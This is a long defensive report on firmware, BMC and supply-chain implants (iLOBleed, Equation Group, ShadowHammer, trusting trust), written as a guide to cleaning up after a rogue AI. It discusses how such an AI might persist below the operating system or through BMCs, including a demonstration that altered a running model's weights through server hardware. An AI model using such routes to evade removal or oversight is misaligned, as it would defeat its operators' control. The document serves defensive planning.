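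The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies found the flaw independently. Google's firmware security team found it in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the code alone, then wrote a fix, tests and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

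*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that the flaw survived four revisions of the code by maintainers, and that neither security auditors nor automated testing caught it. Nine other flaws in EDK II's network code, described in Quarkslab's *PixieFAIL*, became public in January 2024. By then, the package containing this code had had no designated maintainer for about half a year.

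Google and Anthropic both trace the faulty calculation to April 2008, which makes the flaw as a whole 18 years old. Early news coverage gave its age as 16, counting from November 2010, when the mistake entered the code for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

There is similar confusion about which versions the vulnerability affects. Faisal reports that, by Anthropic's account, every release contained the faulty code until the patch. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) notes that TianoCore's advisory lists the development version of 14 September 2026, and too narrowly describes the problem as one of a specific development build.

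Google and Anthropic had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027. But the firmware supplier AMI published the details early, in a public proposal to fix the code, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which reproduces a report by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica. TianoCore released its advisory on 22 October.

The repair of EDK II itself was quick, but the repair of actual servers has been slower. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) gives the position on 2 December:

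- TianoCore had added the fix on 15 October and included it in its November release.
- HPE had fixed firmware for several server families, with builds dated 11 to 13 November.
- Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and offered them for many older boards only on request.
- AMD was referring customers to whoever made their hardware.
- Debian's stable releases had no fix, and Ubuntu was still evaluating the problem.

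Updates from a Linux distributor protect virtual machines that use its firmware package, but they do not change the firmware of a physical server. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes in general.

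By 2 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw, although exploit code was reportedly public. Code that an attacker runs through the flaw runs once and is gone at the next restart, as Goodin's report points out, so the flaw is not itself a form of persistence. But it could give the attacker a chance to install something that lasts.

It exposes servers that start over the network, but not those that start from their own disks. Data centres commonly start servers over the network when setting them up or reinstalling them in bulk, so a company that responded to a rogue AI by reinstalling a whole cluster might expose its servers during the clean-up. ThreatRoundup advises keeping the installation network isolated. After an incident with a rogue AI, that would have to include isolating it from any machine the AI might still control.

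### Many flaws, few known attacks

In its 2024 PKfail research, Binarly, a company that sells firmware inspection, looked for devices that manufacturers had shipped with a test key instead of the secret master key that controls Secure Boot's lists. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection had this problem, as did 8% of those for devices from the previous four years. Binarly listed almost 900 affected devices.

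These percentages describe a collection of firmware images, so they do not show what share of computers in use are vulnerable. They also cover only one kind of mistake. Slides from Binarly (2026) suggest that there are so many others because boot firmware is so large. Binarly counted 7.1 million lines of code in one laptop's boot firmware, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel. A tool reconstructed those lines from the finished software, so the numbers are more useful as a comparison than as a measure of what programmers wrote.

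*AMI Aptio BIOS*, from heise online, reports that in 2025 Binarly rediscovered an old weakness in AMI's firmware that still affected machines in use. An intruder who already had high-level access to such a machine could use the weakness to plant code in the flash chip that would survive a reinstall. Here too, researchers had found the flaw, and there were no reported victims.

Although much firmware is vulnerable, few attackers appear to have exploited it, probably in part because firmware attacks take a lot of work and do not transfer well between machines. ESET found that Sednit had tailored its installation tool to one firmware image and could not easily have reused it elsewhere. Running code through the EDK II flaw likewise requires knowing the target's firmware build. Most criminals can get what they want with much less effort by using malware on the disk.

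That explanation is less comforting when the intruder is an AI. Models can already find serious firmware flaws, as the EDK II case shows. If they also make it easy to adapt an attack to each kind of machine, the small number of past cases will be a poor guide to how common firmware attacks will be. A large AI cluster could make the work easier still, because it may contain thousands of nearly identical servers.

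## Management engines, server controllers and device firmware

LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand all ran on the main processors of the machines they infected. A server also contains other processors that run their own firmware, and some of them start before the main ones. The BMC is the most important of these. Many machines with Intel processors also have a management engine, and the drives, network cards and GPUs have firmware too.

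The BMC matters so much to an AI company because it would probably be used for the clean-up. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, lists installing operating systems and recovering failed machines among a BMC's jobs. An administrator reinstalling thousands of servers would normally use their BMCs instead of visiting each machine. The BMC would restart the server, supply the installation files and relay the server's screen output. An intruder who controlled the BMC could interfere with each of these steps.

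*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a Black Hat talk by the founder of the security company runZero, is the fullest recent account of baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC runs on standby power and keeps its firmware, settings and accounts in its own flash storage, so it is the first thing to run when a technician plugs an infected server back in, even if the disks are new.

*The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) pointed out that IPMI, a common standard for managing servers remotely, allows a BMC full access to the server's memory. In 2019, researchers used that access to recover encryption keys from the memory of a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder with the same access could read passwords or a model's weights.

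On several makers' servers, according to Moore, software with full control of the operating system can also manage the BMC without a BMC password. Makers built this in for administrators' convenience, but a rogue agent with administrator rights on a server might therefore be able to control the BMC without access to the separate management network. Some cloud companies that rent out whole servers already turn the feature off, because a customer could otherwise take over the controller. A BMC's modest processor limits what it could run by itself, but starting or altering a larger program takes much less processing power than running one.

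### Intel's management engine

In November 2017 Intel published a security advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, covering several flaws in its management engine and two closely related systems, one for servers and one for low-power chips. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies had reported a problem, and Intel had then done its own review of the firmware. The affected products included three generations of Core processors and several families of Xeon server processors.

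Intel warned that an attacker could run code invisible to both the user and the operating system. The attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would make some of the machine's security reports about itself unreliable. After an incident, impersonation is the more troubling of the two, because a company might rely partly on those reports to decide whether a machine is clean.

Ermolov and Goryachy demonstrated the main flaw that December by running their own unsigned code on the engine. They called their talk *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* because the engine can keep running on standby power. They needed local access to the machine, so they did not show a way in from the internet. They also did not show that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

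Intel released corrected firmware and a tool for finding affected machines, but owners had to wait for their computer's manufacturer to issue an update for that model. Even after the update, someone able to rewrite the flash chip could put the old, vulnerable version back, a weakness similar to the one that affects Secure Boot.

No public report describes an implant in a management engine on a victim's machine. The closest case predates the advisory. In June 2017, Microsoft described how a hacking group it called PLATINUM had moved files between infected computers using a remote management feature that runs on the engine, so the traffic bypassed the operating system's firewall. But PLATINUM used the feature as Intel had designed it, and its malware was in Windows, so wiping the disk would have removed the malware.

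The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Few organisations inspect this firmware, and an implant there would be very hard to see from the operating system. But security companies have been looking for one since at least 2017, and they found implants in boot firmware, drives and BMCs over roughly the same period.

### Server controllers and iLOBleed

The 2019 Pantsdown flaw affected two widely used BMC chips made by the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Software with full control of the server needed no BMC account to read and change the BMC's memory or reach its flash storage. The flaw came from connections that ASPEED had left open by default. Server makers could close them with a firmware update, but Moore notes that affected parts continued to ship for years.

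That same year, Eclypsium tested whether BMC firmware changes survive when a server passes between customers, in research it named Cloudborne. It rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the machine. IBM prepared the server for its next customer, but the change was still there when Eclypsium rented it again. IBM responded by rewriting every BMC's firmware between customers, even on machines that already reported the latest version, and by changing the passwords. An AI company could do the same with its own servers after an incident.

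By then, criminals had begun to break in through BMCs. Moore dates ransomware attacks that used this route to 2018. In June 2025, CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities for the first time. The flaw was in MegaRAC, AMI's widely used line of BMC firmware. These cases show intruders getting in through BMCs, not leaving code in them.

The documented example of an implant is iLOBleed. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, described it in December 2021 after finding it in iLO 4, the BMC in older Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. It had been in use since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* notes that HPE had fixed the flaw behind the attacks four years earlier. The victims had not installed the update.

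Installing the update after infection would not have helped, because iLOBleed blocked BMC updates while reporting that they had succeeded, and then displayed the new version number. Amnpardaz could still tell an infected BMC from a genuine one, because the infected one's login page did not match the design of the version it displayed.

iLOBleed survived reinstallation of the operating system and replacement of the disks it had wiped. It also controlled the normal update process and supplied the version number, so an administrator could not confirm an update by checking that number. A dependable remedy would have to avoid the normal update process. A technician could write a clean copy of the firmware directly to the BMC's flash chip or replace the board that carries the chip.

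Most of the implants in boot firmware existed to fetch other malware, but iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks on its own, since wiping a disk takes little code. A rogue AI would have more reason to use a BMC to keep access to a server than to destroy the server, and no one has reported an AI doing either.

### When the signature check fails

A BMC that accepts only firmware signed by its maker should reject an altered image. In September 2025, Binarly described two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, in how Supermicro's BMCs checked signatures. An intruder who already had administrator access to the BMC could use either flaw to install malicious firmware that passed the check.

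Supermicro had fixed a related flaw earlier in the year. Binarly told Ars Technica that it then examined the rest of the update process and found worse problems. It said the two flaws offered "unprecedented persistence power" across large numbers of Supermicro servers, including those in AI data centres. Binarly sells firmware inspection, so the word "unprecedented" deserves some caution, but the flaws were real and Supermicro issued corrected firmware. Binarly demonstrated the flaws in its own research and did not report finding any infected servers.

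Installing the corrected firmware protects a sound BMC from later tampering, but it offers much less assurance about a BMC that an intruder has already altered. iLOBleed, for example, faked firmware updates. During a clean-up, a company therefore has to confirm that a BMC is sound before relying on it to install the fix.

### How many controllers are exposed

In 2026, Moore and runZero tried to measure the problem with two large scans, one of management devices reachable over the public internet and one of devices inside company networks. Moore's slides give two slightly different sets of results, and the table uses the later set.

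| Measure | Public internet | Inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices that answered | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that gave a stranger material for guessing a password | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Devices open to takeover without a password, through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, including the flaws runZero found | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

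Companies seem to be no safer inside their own networks. Moore's public total includes decoys, which security researchers set up to attract attackers. They made up about 22% of the devices that answered, and his team did not test them, so including them lowers the public rate. Without them, the rate would be roughly 29%, almost the same as inside companies.

Other published counts differ. TechSpot reported more than 86,000 exposed BMCs from the same research, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. It also reported that as many as 75,000 were open to password guessing, about three times the figure in the slides. Mitchell reports that a separate scan by a company called Lava found 36,872 exposed BMCs, of which nearly 25,000 gave out this material, which supports the lower figure. Lava may have reached a smaller total by using a narrower definition, since its count is close to the number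 of devices that answered Moore's basic IPMI queries.

The password weakness is part of the IPMI standard, so manufacturers cannot fully fix it while following the standard. Security researcher Dan Farmer published it in 2013. An academic survey that year found about 100,000 BMCs exposed on the public internet, and the number has fallen only modestly in the 13 years since.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and several other makers. It also includes OpenBMC, free software that many companies build on for their own controllers, among them NVIDIA. runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC on 15 September, in a post by todb (2026), also titled *Lights Out*.

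These numbers measure how many controllers an intruder might get into, but they are little help in estimating how many could hold a lasting implant. Moore divided an attack into five stages, from a first connection to control of the server itself, and found the last two much harder than the rest. His team confirmed its results on nine physical servers from two makers and tested other products in simulation. Most of its 123 confirmed findings required a valid login. One finding especially relevant to removal was that an intruder could leave a change on several generations of one maker's BMCs that survived a reset. The change did not alter the firmware, so comparing the firmware with a clean copy would not reveal it.

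Moore's team also relied heavily on AI. Over one month, it used 38 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), half of them to measure the extent of the problem. In one test, eight models examined the same piece of HPE's controller code for 12 issues. All eight found six of the issues, but two others were each found by only one model. Most of the leads from the whole project were wrong, and people had to sort through them.

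Current models can do much of the work of firmware research, at least when experts direct them and they have real servers to test on. This weakens the argument that BMC attacks will stay rare because they take so much effort. It doesn't show that a rogue agent could carry out such an attack unnoticed, especially since a failed attempt can crash a controller or leave a trace on the network.

Moore recommends fairly ordinary defences: long, unique usernames, complex passwords, turning off IPMI where possible, blocking the operating system's access to the BMC, and isolating each BMC from the others. The isolation needs checking in person, because some servers' BMCs share the main network port and a company may wrongly believe that its controllers are on a separate network.

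### NVIDIA's study of a server controller

NVIDIA's security team has studied the kind of BMC that its AI servers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used firmware package from AMI. The researchers had a copy of the firmware but not its source code, and they wrote working exploits for nine of the flaws. Moore dates their presentation to 2023.

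Some of the flaws required a BMC login, but at least one did not. With full control of the BMC, the team got into the server's operating system without knowing any user's password. The test server was easier to break into than a well-configured one because Secure Boot was off and the disk was unencrypted. But the team confirmed that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC by changing settings stored on the server's flash chip.

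NVIDIA ran this test on a commercial product in a laboratory, with time and permission. It described the access it gained as a clear path to persistence, but did not report building an implant or finding one in a customer's server. AMI fixed the flaws and sent the fixes to the server makers that use its firmware. NVIDIA advises customers to install such updates promptly, keep BMCs off the internet and watch for unexpected changes to BMC firmware or settings.

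The study gives practical support to the NSA's warning that a compromised BMC could disable Secure Boot. Even if an AI company reinstalled an operating system perfectly, a compromised BMC could later switch off the protection beneath it.

### Altering a model while it runs

In October 2026, Eclypsium altered an AI model through the hardware it ran on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA, whose computing platform Eclypsium used. CNN first reported the work in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

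*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how researchers remotely changed a model's weights after the server had loaded them into memory. In one case, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

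According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's report, the attacker first needed control of either the BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Certain security settings also had to be off. An attacker who controlled the DPU could read and change code and data in the server's memory.

NVIDIA responded that strong memory protections block this route. Eclypsium replied, in effect, that the protections work only if the operator has configured them properly. Both statements can be true, so the practical risk depends on how many AI clusters have the protections switched on, and neither company has published a figure. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA.

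*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on an "integrity gap" between the model that an operator checked and the one producing answers. Companies commonly verify a model by comparing its stored file with a known fingerprint. That check would have passed here because the file on the disk was unchanged. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives another example from the report, in which a small change could make a model that writes software more likely to choose insecure code.

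A company recovering from a rogue AI could delete the rogue system, load a trusted model and confirm that the file was genuine, yet still end up running an altered model. An intruder who still controlled a data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC) could change the model in memory. Restarting the server would reload the correct weights, but the intruder could then change them again. The company would need to restore or replace the compromised component and turn on the memory protections before trusting any model on that server.

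Human researchers, not a rogue AI, chose and made the changes in the demonstration, and nobody stored a model in a BMC or DPU. Published accounts do not describe the changes surviving a restart on their own. Altering some of a running model's weights is also much easier than hiding a whole model, because the victim's GPUs do the computing.

Eclypsium also describes GPUHammer, a cruder experiment that corrupted individual bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU and cut a running model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An operator would soon notice such a large drop. The two altered answers in Eclypsium's demonstration would be harder to catch, because the model could still answer most other questions normally.

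### Firmware in disk drives

The oldest well-known device implant was in hard drives. In February 2015, Kaspersky reported on the Equation Group, a hacking group that security researchers widely link to the NSA. Two of the group's malware platforms included modules that could rewrite the firmware of drives from about a dozen brands. Kaspersky dated the versions it found to 2010 and 2013.

An infected drive could restore malware after its owner had formatted it and reinstalled the operating system. It could also keep a storage area hidden from the operating system. The owner had no straightforward way to check for an infection, because most drives accepted new firmware but offered no way to read back the existing firmware.

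Kaspersky identified more than 500 victims of the Equation Group but found evidence of the drive modules on only a few victims' machines. The group seems to have kept the modules for its most valuable targets, as Sednit did with LoJax. This fits both the view that firmware implants are rare and the firmware specialists' concern that a capable intruder will use one when the target justifies the effort.

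The remedy was to replace the drive. That is quicker and cheaper than replacing a BMC or a tray of GPUs, so a company that had lost control of a capable agent could reasonably destroy every drive in the affected servers without first proving that any were infected. Expensive parts that also contain firmware are harder to deal with, as are new parts that someone has tampered with before delivery.

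The table separates implants that investigators found on victims' machines from attacks that used existing features or flaws, and from demonstrations by researchers. For the demonstrations, it lists repairs for the underlying weakness as the remedy, but a machine that an intruder had already altered could need more.

| Case | Evidence | What it achieved | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group drive firmware (2015) | Implant found in use, few known victims | Survived formatting and reinstallation | Replacing the drive |
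| iLOBleed (2021) | Implant found in use, no public total | Wiped disks and faked BMC updates | Rewriting the BMC's flash from outside, or replacing its board |
| PLATINUM's use of Intel's remote management (2017) | Attackers used a feature, no firmware implant | Moved files past the operating system's firewall | Removing the malware from Windows and securing the feature |
| AMI MegaRAC flaw (listed by CISA in 2025) | Attackers used a flaw, no implant reported | Gave access to the BMC | Updated BMC firmware |
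| Intel management engine flaws (2017) | Laboratory demonstration | Ran unsigned code on the engine | Updated firmware from the computer's maker |
| Pantsdown (2019) | Demonstrated by researchers | Gave the server's software control of the BMC | Firmware that closes the open connections |
| Cloudborne (2019) | Harmless test on a rented cloud server | Left a BMC change in place between customers | Rewriting BMC firmware between customers |
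| NVIDIA's BMC study (2023) | Laboratory demonstration | Reached the operating system and disabled Secure Boot | AMI's updates and an isolated management network |
| Supermicro validation flaws (2025) | Demonstrated by researchers | Made altered BMC firmware pass as genuine | Updated BMC firmware |
| runZero's BMC research (2026) | Tests on nine servers, simulations and network scans | Took control of BMCs, in some cases without a password | Makers' updates, isolation and stronger passwords |
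| Eclypsium and NVIDIA's demonstration (2026) | Laboratory demonstration with some protections off | Changed a running model's answers | Memory protections, and restoring the compromised DPU or BMC |

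## Supply-chain implants and the search for a clean source

Most remedies for infected drives, BMCs and other devices need something from outside the machine, such as a replacement part, a firmware image or an update from the manufacturer. These remedies fail if the part or file is also compromised. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with a product before it reaches the customer, who then unknowingly installs the malware.

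A rogue AI on a company's network would struggle to physically tamper with hardware in a warehouse. But it might be able to reach the systems the company would normally use to recover, such as its internal update server, the machines that build its software, or any backups connected to the network.

### Equipment intercepted on its way to the buyer

The NSA advises companies on firmware security, but it has also tampered with equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article leaked in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, where they installed "beacon implants" that later contacted the agency. They then repackaged the devices and sent them on.

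Some of the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment for its internet backbone. Several months later, one of the implants contacted the NSA. The agency discovered that a mobile phone network used the same backbone, and began collecting records of who called whom and where they were.

The article's author was writing for colleagues and had a reason to make the operations sound successful, but little reason to invent them. The article gives no total. Der Spiegel had already reported in December 2013 on the diverted deliveries and the "load stations" where staff altered the equipment, according to Computerworld. The German magazine also reported that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of that year, according to an extract in MacDailyNews (2013). The agency reached most of them over the internet, so interception was the less common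 method.

Der Spiegel also obtained a 50-page catalogue of the NSA's tools. Schneier (2013), in *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit*, reproduces an entry for an implant that sat in the boot firmware of Juniper firewalls and kept other malware in place. Der Spiegel found no sign that the manufacturers in the catalogue had helped the NSA or knew about the tools.

A product from an honest manufacturer can therefore still arrive compromised. The buyer of a single new server may also have nothing to compare it with.

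### The hijacked ASUS update service

ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, installed a program called Live Update on most of its machines. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), the program updated drivers, applications and boot firmware. Intruders used it to distribute malware from at least June to November 2018. Kaspersky (2019) discovered the operation in January 2019 and named it ShadowHammer.

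Estimates of its reach vary. Kaspersky suggested that more than a million people might have received the altered software, while CERT-EU estimated that around 500,000 computers were potentially affected. Kaspersky's fuller report that April gives a firmer figure of more than 57,000 among its own users and describes the worldwide total as unknown.

The intruders were targeting far fewer machines than that. Kaspersky extracted a little over 600 network adapter addresses from more than 200 samples of the malware. The malware tried to download a further program on computers with one of these addresses and did almost nothing on the rest, which made it very hard to notice. If the estimate of a million is right, the intruders reached more than 1,600 computers for every address on the list.

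The altered files had valid ASUS signatures. ASUS had signed at least 3,000 genuine files with the same two certificates, so revoking them would have been disruptive. A month after Kaspersky reported the problem, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the certificates. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the maker's signing key signed the file, but that person may not work for the maker.

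The malware Kaspersky described was in Windows programs, not in firmware, so wiping the disk should have removed it. But an owner who did this in the summer of 2018 and then downloaded updates from ASUS could have reinstalled it.

ASUS released a fix and a tool for finding affected machines. In December 2025 CISA added the malware to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* explains that the warning refers to the 2018 operation. ASUS had stopped supporting the update program in 2021.

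Kaspersky found similar malware in signed software from three other Asian companies, including two video games. In these cases, the intruders seemed to have inserted the malicious code while the companies were building the software. They had either obtained the source code or interfered with the build on the companies' premises.

### The disputed Supermicro chips

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to Supermicro's server motherboards. According to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*, Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed intelligence and corporate sources. The operatives had supposedly bribed or deceived people at Supermicro's subcontractors. In an extract in HSToday, one official said that almost 30 companies were affected, and three senior Apple insiders said that Apple found the chips in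 2015.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies. The British agency also asked anyone with credible intelligence to come forward, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. The US director of national intelligence later said he had seen no evidence of tampering with Supermicro's products.

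Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, the longer story added claims that the Pentagon had found thousands of servers sending data to China in 2010, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had opened an investigation in 2012. Several technology employees told Bloomberg that the FBI had briefed them.

Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations". It said an outside security firm it hired had found no malicious chips, and that no customer or government agency had ever told it about any. The NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm the incident had happened.

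Hackett (2021) noted in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* that Bloomberg had never retracted the first story, but that the second relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. He thought some kind of espionage might have happened, and asked why nobody had produced one of the chips.

The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and officials who have seen no evidence may not have inspected the motherboards. But the denials were unusually direct. If almost 30 companies had received these chips, it is surprising that apparently not one chip has surfaced publicly in the eight years since. The claim remains unproven, so this is not a documented case of a hardware implant.

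Supermicro's more recent troubles don't settle the matter. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer* (Gerut, 2026) describes investigations into the smuggling of servers with NVIDIA chips into China. Those investigations are unrelated to added spy chips, and the BMC flaws that Binarly found in 2025 were firmware mistakes.

If an implant of this kind did exist, rewriting all of a server's firmware would not remove it. The owner would have to replace the motherboard, and a new one from the same factory might have the same chip.

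### Why reading the source code is not enough

A company that distrusts a program might rebuild it from its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. A program called a compiler translates the source code into an executable, which the computer runs. If the company reads all the source code and finds nothing wrong, it seems reasonable to expect a clean executable.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained why this can fail. The compiler is also an executable, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one. Something in the old executable can therefore pass into the new one without appearing in the source code.

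Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character that computers store as the number 11. At first, the compiler's source code has to include the number. Once that code has been compiled into a working compiler, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later compiler gets the number from the one before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

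Thompson then did the same with malicious code. His altered compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it copied the malicious code into that version. He could then delete all of that code from the compiler's source, and it would still return each time someone rebuilt the compiler.

Ken Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect someone using untrusted code. He added that such tampering would be harder to detect in lower-level programs, and almost impossible in microcode, the instructions inside a processor.

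Thompson tried this at Bell Labs and later said the compiler never left the company. Accounts differ on whether anyone there noticed. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) states that nobody ever detected it. But *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, relays a story that a colleague became suspicious because the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

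### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's dissertation gives a practical way to check a compiler, developing an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, the owner has a suspect compiler and the source code it supposedly came from, and the compiler's makers built it using an earlier copy of itself. The owner also needs a second, unrelated compiler. The check, which Wheeler calls diverse double-compiling, has three steps:

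1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step will look different from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But both supposedly came from the same source code, so they should behave identically. Wheeler compares this to using two different compilers to build a program that prints the answer to 2 + 2. The executables will almost certainly differ, but both should print 4. Likewise, the new compiler should produce exactly the file that an honest copy of the suspect compiler would have produced.

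The test is whether c(s, c(s, T)) = A, where c(s, X) is the result of compiling source code s with compiler X, T is the unrelated compiler, and A is the suspect one.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works if its assumptions hold, and he tried it on four compilers. One was a Lisp compiler with deliberate malicious changes, and another was GCC, which programmers use very widely. The main assumptions are:

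- Nothing in the unrelated compiler, the machine it runs on or the comparison tool alters the result. The compiler can have bugs, or even malware, if they don't affect this particular job.
- The unrelated compiler understands the programming language in the way the source code requires.
- The compiler being checked gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

To defeat the test, an intruder would also have to corrupt the unrelated compiler or the testing process. Wheeler suggests making this harder by using a compiler that shares no history with the suspect one or is much older, or by running the test on a different kind of computer.

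A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to check the source code for malicious instructions, although that is much easier than checking an executable. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption was false, possibly for an innocent reason.

The method can also cover the operating system and boot firmware. Chips are much harder to check. Comparing two chips might require an electron microscope, and manufacturers often change a chip's layout without telling its designers. Even a successful test would apply only to the chip tested.

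### Reproducible builds

A build is the process of turning source code into a finished program. It is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same file.

Many ordinary builds fail this test for trivial reasons. The finished file may contain the build time or a folder name, or its makers may not have noted which version of the compiler they used. Wheeler had trouble recreating the GCC compiler in Fedora, a version of Linux, even with help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora.

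If a build is reproducible, several organisations can repeat it separately and compare fingerprints of the results. An intruder who controls only one build machine then cannot change the program unnoticed, because that machine's file will not match the others. This comparison could have exposed the altered ASUS files despite their valid signatures, and might also have exposed the altered games, unless the intruders had changed the source code.

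Reproducible builds do not solve Thompson's problem, because organisations that use the same corrupted compiler will all produce the same corrupted file. The compiler therefore needs a separate check, such as Wheeler's.

Much server firmware is also proprietary, so customers cannot rebuild it. Wheeler suggests that for proprietary software, a trusted organisation could see the source code in confidence, repeat the build and publish the fingerprints.

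### Choosing what to rebuild from

After an incident, the safest starting point is usually a copy the intruder never had a chance to change. This means copying firmware, operating systems and build tools before the intrusion and keeping the copies offline. Wheeler recommends protected copies of the original media, ideally several stored separately by different people, so that the owner can compare them. He also advises running the checks on isolated machines rebuilt from trustworthy media.

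The copies may have to be quite old. Kaspersky discovered ShadowHammer about seven months after it began, and the NSA's implant in Syria took several months to make contact. A company that keeps only its last few weeks of backups might have none from before the intrusion.

Restoring an old copy also restores its flaws. Boot firmware from early 2026, for example, may still have the EDK II network-boot flaw. A company could restore the old version while the server is disconnected, then install later updates after checking their fingerprints through a separate channel. The list of correct fingerprints has to be kept offline, because an intruder who can change a file on the network may be able to change the list.

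If a company uses independent suppliers, an intruder has to compromise more than one of them. This is especially useful when the company has to replace a whole appliance, since the original supplier may have been the source of the problem. Spare parts bought before the incident also help, because an intruder who knows about the incident can predict an urgent order for replacements and try to intercept it.

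Two server brands may be less independent than they appear, because many manufacturers build on EDK II or AMI's firmware. A company could replace every server with a competitor's model and still run much of the same code.

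## Whether a large model could fit: storage, memory and speed

The firmware implants researchers have found were small programs, but a rogue AI depends on a model, and the largest public models take up more than a terabyte. Published specifications are enough to work out whether a model that size could hide below the operating system.

To run a model, an intruder needs storage for the weights, enough memory to hold them while it runs, and hardware fast enough to produce useful output. The boot firmware's flash chip has so little storage that memory and speed hardly matter. BMCs have more room, and a few could hold a small model, but no documented BMC comes close to holding a large one.

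### How much space the weights take

A model's weights consist of individual numbers called parameters. The space they need is:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits per parameter, or compress them to 8 or 4 bits at some cost in accuracy.

A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at 4 bits each takes 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB, and storing them at 16 bits each takes 5.6 TB.

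*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same two figures and says the model ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on a leaderboard based on real users' work with agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has to stand in for them here.

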